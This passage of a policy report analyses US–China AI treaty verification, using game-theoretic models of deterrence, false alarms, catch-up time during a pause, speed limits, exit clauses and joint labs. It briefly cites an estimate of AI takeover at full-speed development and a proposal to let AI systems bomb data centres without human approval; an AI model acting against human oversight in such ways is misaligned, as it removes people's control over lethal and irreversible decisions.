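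Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they aren't racing, and the leader has no reason to race either. The leader might hide the project, which they think is unlikely for something so large. Or its rivals might believe they could win, which requires a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety. Spying by rivals doesn't help the leader. If they can steal its work, they keep up, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

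The argument applies to a state that breaks an agreement in order to win, since its rival would have the same reason to attack when it found out. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would be in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, because it faces war, loss of control and a possible coup by whoever runs the system, and the state it deceives gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if

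odds that the rival holds back > (both race − deceived) ÷ (both hold back − race alone)

With the paper's numbers, a state should comply if it sees even an 11 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 8) that its rival will. The paper concludes that verification could be far from perfect.

That conclusion depends heavily on giving being deceived a value of zero. If being deceived means losing the state's independence, its value might be −100, and that change alone raises the necessary confidence from 11 to about 93 per cent. Katzke and Futerman could reply that an open race is nearly as deadly. If a race between the two states is worth −90, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. Their case for trusting an imperfect agreement therefore depends on how dangerous the race is. A government that thinks it could survive a race but not a betrayal will demand very good verification.

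### When nobody knows how close the prize is

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes well-informed states, but a real government would have to decide whether to attack without knowing how close its rival was to a decisive capability. It might reason that an attack is worthwhile if

chance that the rival is about to succeed × chance that the attack stops it > cost of the attack ÷ loss if the rival succeeds

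Suppose an attack would do a fifth as much harm as the rival's success and would work half the time. The government should attack if it puts the danger above 40 per cent. If the rival's success would be only half as bad, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Retaliation from a nuclear power might do as much harm as losing the race, in which case no amount of evidence would justify the attack. So the argument does not justify open war between the United States and China unless the attacker believes the war would stay limited, as Katzke and Futerman think it might.

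A state that is unsure about timing has a further reason to wait, because it will have better evidence next year. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, which builds this doubt into a model of war, finds that models predict too many wars when they assume states foresee shifts in power. States that keep updating their estimates from past and present capabilities fight less often, although fear of a future shift still causes some wars.

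Waiting is much harder when programmes can be hidden. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines a state that can shift the balance of power by investing in weapons. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war, fought to stop an enemy from growing stronger, deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to reveal its new strength only when its rival can no longer prevent it. The rival knows this and may attack on inconclusive evidence.

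Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit a state that is not arming. This makes sense if the threat of an effective attack deters most states from arming, because a larger share of the states still under suspicion would then be innocent. Their example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Washington justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is better evidence of what the United States might do to a weak country than of what it would do to China.

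Sabotage between great powers may be closer to the Iraqi case, because the attacker expects to suffer little from it. If a cyberattack would hurt the attacker a twentieth as much as the rival's success would, and works half the time, it is worthwhile once the chance that the rival is cheating exceeds 10 per cent. A government could then rationally sabotage a programme that it thought was probably innocent. A victim that had kept the agreement would conclude that the attacker was preparing to break it.

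### False alarms

A monitoring system that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of cheating in a given year, and the system detects 80 per cent of violations but gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without cheating. By Bayes' rule, after an alarm there is only about a 30 per cent chance that the rival is cheating.

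If the government regards cheating as harmful but survivable, it can wait for a second sign. A second sign that was independent and as reliable as the first would raise the probability of cheating from 30 to 77 per cent. If the government thinks that cheating threatens its survival, it may be willing to act even when the probability is below 30 per cent. It would then act on the first alarm, and seven times out of ten the rival would not have cheated.

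The danger remains even if both sides comply. If the chance of a false alarm is 10 per cent each year, a state that complies for ten years has a 65 per cent chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If two states monitor each other, the chance that at least one of them receives a false alarm rises to 88 per cent. When a state believes that cheating threatens its survival, its threats may be more credible to a cheater, but the agreement also becomes more dangerous for a partner that complies, because a false alarm could lead the state to carry out those threats.

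A government that responds to weak evidence by quietly preparing to resume its own development and asking for an inspection will lose some money and trust if the alarm is false. If it sabotages a data centre instead, it may start the conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent. A government that has only a few weeks before a cheater's lead becomes decisive will find it hard to choose the milder response, even if it knows the alarm is probably false.

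An accused state may also be unable to prove its innocence. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons, but the United States invaded four months later. Washington suspected that the weapons were somewhere else, and no number of visits could disprove that. The same would be true of a suspected hidden data centre. An agreement could make accusations easier to settle by requiring the accuser to name a site for inspectors to visit, although a government that had learned of the site from a spy might refuse in order to protect the spy.

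## How much time to respond does an agreement need?

A government can wait for better evidence of cheating only if it will still have time to act on that evidence. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time it needs. The paper's inputs are illustrative, and no evidence supports some of them, so its dates are not forecasts. Its reasoning is more useful than the dates because it shows how an agreement can become unsafe while both countries comply with it.

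### Plan A

Gan tests the kind of agreement that the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 under the name Plan A. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI advance gradually, and pause in 2035 at the level of the best human experts. They restart in 2040 and build superintelligence that year, a decade later than they otherwise would have. The group calls this a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

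Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan, gives the fullest summary. Under the plan, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all to licensed data centres that auditors from both sides could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

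Plan A therefore deals with hidden data centres by keeping them small. But a government could also cheat with the chips in its declared data centres, and the number of those chips would keep growing throughout the agreement.

### Catch-up time

If the leading country halts, the country behind it (the follower) closes the gap in two ways. It does its own research, and it copies what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Let a be the progress the follower makes each month by its own research, G the gap in capability when the leader halts, and δ the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying. The gap then shrinks by a + δG a month, and the follower catches up after

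T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

The follower copies quickly while the gap is wide but slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. If δ is 13.2 per cent and u is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, although it was only six months behind when both countries were advancing.

Gan takes those two periods from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They imply that copying initially provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured that share, and much depends on it.

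While both countries keep to a pause, neither advances, so the gap between them stays the same. But in Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so research capacity, which grows with the square root of computing power, doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same gap to close but can do its own research twice as fast. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

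A treaty with a fixed standard of detection would therefore become less safe each month. If inspectors need ten months to find a violation and it begins on the treaty's first day, they will find it two months before the cheater catches up. If it begins a year later, the cheater will catch up before they find it.

Gan defines the response window as catch-up time minus the time the victim needs to restart its own programme. The window doesn't include conversion time, because Gan assumes the victim loses as soon as it is overtaken.

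### How much monitoring is enough?

Each country in Gan's model can pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 and control over what follows is worth 4, which the countries share equally unless only one of them advances. A catastrophe destroys both values. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What a country does | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
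| Cooperates while its rival does too (C) | 10% | 2.5 |
| Breaks out, and its rival does not respond (T) | 20% | 3.2 |
| Races against its rival (R) | 40% | 1.0 |
| Waits while its rival advances (S) | 20% | 0.6 |

For example, the payoff for cooperating is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what its rival does, so both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

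Monitoring can change that. If it produces proof of cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of catching a cheater within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). When inspectors find the cheating in time, the victim restarts and the cheater gets only the race payoff. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

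**m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383**

There is also a limit to what the countries will pay. Each unit of monitoring costs each of them η, which Gan sets at 27. A country will sign only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as racing after it has paid:

**m ≤ (C − R) / η = 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056**

The agreement can hold only while the monitoring it needs costs no more than this. The shortest window that meets this condition is 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

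| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After two years, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. Even before month 18.9, the result shows only that cooperation is possible, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

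### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Copying provides 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
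| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | It cannot start |
| The leader would gain 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Agreements between similar rivals are harder to keep safe. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and did not rely on copying, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

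Plan A would narrow the gap between the rivals by publishing AI research and letting other countries catch up. By the plan's figures, the United States now has about ten times China's computing power but would have less than twice as much by 2040. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is most likely to refuse the concessions that would attract Beijing. In Gan's model, those concessions would also shorten the time each side has to respond.

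Matched safety research has the opposite effect. If the follower does as much of it as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, a pause becomes less likely to end in catastrophe. In Gan's illustration, the risk falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window shrinks to 5.4 months.

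Gan's example doesn't match Plan A closely. It pauses AI earlier, when systems can automate machine-learning engineering but can't yet outperform the best scientists, and the pause lasts three years instead of five. Computing power also grows fourfold each year in Gan's example, but only about 1.3 to 2 times a year from 2034 in Plan A. At a rate in the middle of that range, the growth that takes 18.9 months in Gan's example would take nearly five years, about as long as Plan A's pause. This is the reference's own rough estimate, and it doesn't account for the rivals being more similar in Plan A, which would shorten the time.

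Gan also assumes that the follower cheats with its whole research programme. A hidden site with 1.5 per cent of the programme's computing power would do its own research at about 12 per cent of the normal speed (√0.015). By this report's calculation using Gan's equations, such a site would need about two years to catch a halted leader, or nearly three if it received no new chips. Tracking chips therefore gives more time to respond, and keeping new chips away from hidden sites would stop that time from shrinking as computing power grows.

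Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the main projects, with far more chips, could probably do so within months, which would make the present race even more frightening. He is right that this assumption makes both the hidden project and the present race more dangerous, but a government would still have to decide which of them it is more likely to survive.

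### Would the victim carry out its threat?

Monitoring deters a cheater only if the victim would restart its own programme after catching it. Restarting means joining a dangerous race, so the victim has to prefer that to waiting. In Gan's model it does so if

(1 − p₂) × χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

The left side is the control the victim would recover (its share χ of Z), multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe when both countries advance. The right side is the extra cost of developing AI instead of pausing (c − d), plus the expected loss of the value of survival (Y) from the extra risk. With the baseline numbers, the left side (1.2) is greater than the right side (0.8), so the threat is credible.

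The leader's threat to race is not credible at the start of the pause under the AI Futures Project's example of the risks, in which full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an AI takeover. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises to 80 per cent if both countries race from that point. The leader would then rather be overtaken than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold only until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive. Extreme fear of AI may therefore lead a government to want a pause but also leave it unable to deter cheating.

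If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement can hold only until month 0.1. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until month 5.3.

Plan A uses a different threat, called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres somewhere China could seize them, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. Each country's new chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the other country. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing, ideally without starting a war.

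The threat is meant to solve what critics call the "dry tinder" problem. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and another 100 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Using that estimate, Davidson finds that an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* adds that a failed pause could leave the world worse off than no pause, with more computing power and less political will to stop again.

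Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike, and here it would deter the victim from punishing the cheater, because the cheater would destroy the victim's data centres in return. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because the destruction would cut its computing power from about half of America's to a tenth. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild.

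He also fears that detection within days might be too slow. Kokotajlo answers that research data centres should publish their logs in real time, so that rival companies and governments could spot a violation almost at once. That would speed up detection but wouldn't make the victim less reluctant to act. Davidson suggests letting AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, but a false alarm could then lead them to destroy the data centres of a country that had kept the agreement.

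### Deterrence and assurance

An agreement can deter a rival by making it expect to lose by cheating, yet still fail to provide assurance, which means that the other side will be safe even if the rival cheats anyway. In Gan's example, at the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, inspectors catch a cheater in time in only 32 per cent of cases. A breakout succeeds in the other 68 per cent.

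That can be enough to deter cheating because the model's cheater gains only 0.7 by succeeding (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if caught. The victim's payoff while its rival advances, S, doesn't appear in either limit on monitoring. If being overtaken meant the victim lost its independence, so that S were −100 instead of 0.6, the critical window would still be 6.9 months and the agreement could still hold until month 18.9.

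Real governments can't be sure that a rival is deterred, because they don't know how much it values a breakout or whether it expects to be caught. By this reference's own arithmetic, at the start of the pause and with the minimum monitoring, signing is better than racing if the chance that the rival cheats anyway is below 36 per cent, or below 0.9 per cent if S is −100. A government would accept more risk if it thought an open race could also destroy it, but it would still need far more confidence in its rival than Gan's calculation requires.

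If defection is existential, a government will want to limit the chance that a breakout succeeds, not merely make it a bad bet. Gan gives the formula: to keep that chance below β, monitoring has to produce at least ln(1/β)/w findings a month. To hold it to 5 per cent over a 12-month window, again by this reference's arithmetic, requires

ln(20) / 12 ≈ 0.25 findings a month

That is about 4.5 times the most either side would pay in the example. It would cost each country 6.7, more than twice what cooperation is worth. If the countries paid only for the monitoring they could afford, they would need a 54-month response window to reach the same standard.

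The standard is less demanding than its cost suggests. At a rate of 0.25 findings a month, inspectors take four months on average to find a violation, far longer than they might need in a declared data centre that they monitor closely. The obstacle in the example is the cost of monitoring, a figure Gan chose for illustration. If that cost fell by about 78 per cent, both countries could afford the 5 per cent standard at the start of the pause. But at a hidden site, finding a violation in four months may be impossible at any price.

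Gan also assumes that every finding is true. If more monitoring produced more false alarms, a government with enough monitoring to feel safe might restart the race by mistake.

### What if the cheater is overtaken again?

Gan's model assumes that being overtaken is decisive, which is its most important limit for the question of survival. Gan shows that it may not be. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader notices nothing for all 36 months, the follower passes the halted leader. But when the leader restarts on schedule, it is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6.

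The follower loses because, once it is ahead, it has nobody to copy. Its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed under the same conditions. In this reference's run of Gan's equations, the follower has covered about a fifth of the distance to the final milestone by the time the leader restarts, and the leader passes it again within two months. The follower would be ahead for about 26 months.

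If the winner is whoever reaches the final milestone first, this breakout fails. If a temporary lead is enough to disable the other side's forces, 26 months could be plenty of time for cyber operations, though perhaps not for building new weapons. The model can't show which is the case because it doesn't include weapons or armies.

This result should reassure Washington more than Beijing. The leader in the model, like the United States, starts ahead and does research much faster. If it cheated at full speed from the start of the pause, it would reach the final milestone in 18 months. If it started cheating two years in, it would need only 6.5 months, because it would have far more computing power. Gan's main example assumes that China has 12 months to respond to American cheating, however late in the pause the cheating begins. If American cheating instead becomes decisive after the equivalent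 of 12 months of full-speed progress, and growing computing power shortens that time too, the agreement can hold only until month 12.4.

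## Which limited agreements would be safe?

A state can safely sign an agreement if a rival would gain little by breaking it, or if the state gives up nothing it would need to protect itself. Four of the six agreements in the table meet at least one of these conditions, but they would do the least to slow the race.

| Agreement | What a cheater gains | How soon it could use the gain | What the complying state gives up | Could defection be existential? |
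|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Secrecy about its own accidents, news of its rival's | At once | Some secrecy | No |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Faster retaliation | At once | The option of automatic launch | No |
| Ban on AI-assisted bioweapons | A weapon that cannot destroy nuclear forces | Probably years | Nothing it had not already renounced | Not because of the agreement |
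| Advance declaration of large training runs | A secret project and its rival's timetable | Months | Secrecy about its plans | Very unlikely |
| Limit on the rate of progress | A growing lead | Months for cyber operations, years for new weapons | Part of its speed | Possibly, if the cheating stays hidden for long |
| Full pause | A lead that grows faster | The same, but starting sooner | All its progress | Possibly, and more easily than with a speed limit |

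### Agreements that leave military strength alone

A government could break an incident agreement by hiding an accident or lying about one. It might also learn from its rival's honest reports, so a careful report would describe the danger but not the flaw behind it. A more worrying way to cheat would be to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident and gain a few hours or days. That would work only if the victim stopped defending itself while it waited for an explanation, which no incident channel requires. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two governments first establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. Without a shared definition, neither could tell whether the other had broken the agreement.

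A state that broke an agreement by secretly letting an AI system order a nuclear launch could retaliate faster, perhaps even after its leaders had died, but it would be no better at destroying the other side's weapons. The complying state can prepare for the loss of its leaders in other ways, such as by giving officers launch authority in advance. The main danger of cheating is an accidental war, which could destroy both countries, but that danger would be no smaller without the agreement.

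The broader November 2026 understanding is harder to judge. Treasury Secretary Bessent says that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi asked only that AI stay "under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

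A strict version of the understanding would reduce military capability. If one army's drones waited for an officer's approval before every attack and the other's did not, the army that kept the rule might lose a battle over Taiwan. Neither government seems likely to apply the understanding so strictly. Seven weeks before they reached it, the American secretary of war announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

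A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would add to a promise both countries have already made. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids these weapons however a state designs them, so the new agreement would mainly commit each government to stop AI systems from helping anyone, including terrorists, to make them. A complying state would give up no legal weapon. If negotiators drafted the ban carefully, the state could also keep developing vaccines and better ways to detect outbreaks. It would need these defences because a secret weapons laboratory doesn't need a large data centre, and inspectors might never find it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that no party has withdrawn from the convention. However, the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, and Russia accuses the United States.

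A secret biological weapons programme, like the Soviet one, could do terrible harm but would leave the victim able to retaliate. The worst case is an attack that nobody can trace, because the threat of retaliation might not deter it. But owning biological weapons would not protect a country from such an attack, so it would be no safer without the ban.

A government is more likely to defect through neglect. It might let its companies publish models with weak safeguards because strict ones would drive customers away. Terrorists could then use those models against either country, so both governments have a reason to comply. This may be why Amodei is more hopeful about the bioweapons ban than about the speed limit or the pause.

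An agreement to declare large training runs in advance would still let each state train whatever it liked. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and neither had to give up any missiles. A state that hid a training run would learn its rival's timetable while keeping its own secret, but the rival could still be training an equally good model. Declared data centres would be easier targets for sabotage, so a declaration might state the size and date of a run but not its location. The main risk is that a government believes its rival's declarations are complete and therefore spends less on spying and defence.

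A state that signed all four agreements would keep almost every weapon and research programme it would have had without them. A rival that broke them could still become dangerous, but the agreements would not be the reason. Restricting so little is also their weakness, because both states could comply with all four and still race at full speed towards superintelligence.

### Agreements that slow development

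A speed limit would take longer than a pause to expose the state that keeps it. Suppose that the leader is seven months ahead at the present pace of progress, and that an agreement allows both countries a certain share of that pace. If the follower cheats by continuing at the full pace, it draws level after

**lead ÷ (1 − permitted share of the present pace)**

If the leader cheats instead, its lead starts growing on the first day.

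| Permitted pace | When a cheating follower draws level | Leader's lead after cheating for a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (full pause) | 7 months | 19 months |
| Half the present pace | 14 months | 13 months |
| Four-fifths of the present pace | 35 months | 9.4 months |

These figures leave out copying, growth in computing power and delays from secrecy. They also apply only to a cheater that goes no faster than companies do today. If using AI systems to do AI research made the cheater three times as fast, it would close the seven-month gap in 2.8 months under the half-speed limit and in 2.3 months under a full pause. A speed limit is therefore much safer than a pause when the cheater moves at today's pace, but hardly safer if AI is speeding up its research.

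A cap on training compute would also slow AI progress without stopping it, as Finke points out, because better data and algorithms would still bring improvements. Negotiators could therefore agree on a compute limit without knowing how fast AI would improve under it.

A cheater that takes the lead still needs time to convert it into a decisive advantage and, against a nuclear power, faces the threat of retaliation. Under a half-speed limit, a leader that detected ordinary cheating within six months would still be four months ahead. Under a full pause, it would be only one month ahead and would have to restart work it had stopped. For a state without nuclear weapons, or one whose deterrent depended on continued AI research, even the speed limit could be too dangerous.

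### Why the leader and the follower judge the same deal differently

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, gives the clearest account of this disagreement. It models two states that each either race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. A catastrophe is worth −C to both. The paper puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if the winner raced, based on surveys of AI researchers, and at zero if the winner paused.

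When both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the gap in capability and σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The larger σ is, the less the outcome depends on who is ahead. If one state pauses while the other races, the racer's odds of winning rise by a factor of e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

A state will keep a pause that its rival is also keeping if

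**C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × rival's chance of winning − 1**

It will pause even though its rival is racing if

**C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × rival's chance of winning − 1**

The follower is more likely than the leader to lose to its rival, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. The table shows the values of C that these formulas give for three sizes of lead, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the harshest settings that the paper charts.

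| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Both race (Preemption) | Both pause if each trusts the other (Trust) | Leader pauses, follower races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In the last row, breaking the pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, but raises the leader's only from 88 to 97 per cent. A pause in this model makes the race safer but does not end it, so the state that is ahead when the pause begins will probably still win. The leader can therefore regard the pause as prudent, while the follower regards it as accepting eventual defeat.

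A smaller prize makes a pause easier to keep. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the follower in the last row would keep a mutual pause once C reached 2.2, not 3.6. Evidence that an AI lead could not disarm a nuclear power would make losing safely worth more, and a promise to respect the loser's independence might too. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes the war games that Katzke and Futerman cite. After years of running these games, the Western researchers have grown more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. But by the time the loser needs that protection, the winner might be strong enough to break the promise.

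More uncertainty also helps, because a state that doubts whether anyone can win has less reason to cut corners. With σ at 0.2 and the two states level, a mutual pause becomes possible when C is about 0.8, half the earlier threshold.

Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to cut corners strongest when rivals are nearly level. Goldstein and Salib (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, arguing that a close race favours a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might run, but two runners who are both at the starting line would do better to cancel the race.

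The two arguments are compatible because the runners can cancel the race together and know they have done so, while the states in the model must choose separately. In the first row of the table, both states prefer a mutual pause across a wide range of fears, but each will race if it expects the other to. A close race makes an agreement more valuable but also makes each side more worried about whether the other will comply. By the paper's formulas, racing is hardest to avoid when the leader has a modest advantage, with about a 79 per cent chance of winning.

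The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In its model, each state chooses once, with no inspectors and no chance to respond to cheating. The preprint's claim that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI relies largely on open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. The American government has since changed course. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

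### Nuclear protection and readiness

The most useful safeguard for a deeper agreement is a nuclear deterrent that would survive an attack by a more advanced rival. Each nuclear state can mostly provide this for itself, so an agreement should leave both sides free to strengthen their deterrents, including with AI that the agreement permits.

Rivals could also promise not to use AI against each other's nuclear command systems. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). The pledge alone does not protect any country's submarines, but the talks would be a natural place to negotiate such a promise.

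Better protection for a state's deterrent costs money, and a rival may mistake it for preparation for war. Its main weakness is that no state can be sure it has found every flaw in its deterrent. It also doesn't help Taiwan, which has no deterrent to protect.

A state can also stay ready to resume AI development. In 1963, the American military chiefs supported the partial nuclear test ban on condition that the United States stayed able to resume atmospheric tests promptly. For AI, this would mean keeping research teams together, maintaining data centres and rehearsing a restart. It would be expensive, because companies would own chips worth billions of dollars that they could not fully use. The main weakness is that a rival could not tell whether a state was preparing to respond to a violation or to commit one. If both sides could restart within a week, each could respond to a violation faster,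 but could also commit one faster.

### Short terms and a way out

An agreement that expires soon limits how long a state has to live with a mistake. In a July 2026 paper, Finke examines how a cap on training compute might end, and finds that no comparable treaty defines the conditions that would make it unnecessary. Finke judges possible conditions by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether anything similar has worked before.

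| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project begins | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

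The condition for lifting the limits that best tracks the danger has little precedent, and experts disagree on how much improvement would be enough. Counting incidents is simpler, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause one.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for safely raising the limits. If the parties rejected those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it.

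Finke chose four months because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. In the scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up, so the members need time to stay ahead of it. A member planning to leave could prepare before giving notice, leaving the others less warning than the text suggests. Still, an open exit is far less dangerous than a secret breakout, because everyone can restart together.

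Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of North Korea's disputed exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. That seems unwise, because a government that fears for its survival will leave whether or not the text allows it, and its rivals are better off if it leaves openly.

Five years may also be too long. In Gan's example, the time to respond to cheating shrinks so quickly that the agreement becomes unsafe in less than two years. A one-year term would let the parties strengthen monitoring or end the agreement before that happened, but each renewal would give both sides a new chance to demand concessions. The agreement is weakest in the last few months of a term, when companies that expect the limits to lapse will prepare to race and each government will see the other's companies doing so.

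### Sharing models

If both countries had the same models, neither could gain an advantage from a better one. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that a country can give its rival a copy of a model at almost no cost and still use the original. They also acknowledge that a state could cheat by sharing an inferior model and keeping its best one secret.

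To solve this, they propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. Both governments would put their AI investment into the joint laboratory, so that it had the best researchers and the most computing power. It would make one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power used to run models (inference compute) roughly equally. Otherwise one might run thousands of times as many copies as the other.

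The United States would make most of the concessions, since it would give up its lead in models and most of its lead in computing power. Having equally capable models also would not make the two countries' militaries equally strong, because China has a larger manufacturing base.

The joint laboratory's weakest point is still that a government could run a secret project. Goldstein and Salib argue that inspectors could worry less about other laboratories as long as the joint one remained the best. But a government could keep a few researchers and a hidden data centre at home, learn everything the joint laboratory knew, and add its own discoveries. It would then start its breakout from the frontier, whereas China would start several months behind if it cheated today.

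### Trade as leverage

China may refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from this premise and calls on the United States to threaten to restrict trade to encourage a mutual deal. Washington could also punish Chinese cheating by reimposing any restrictions it had lifted in return for the deal.

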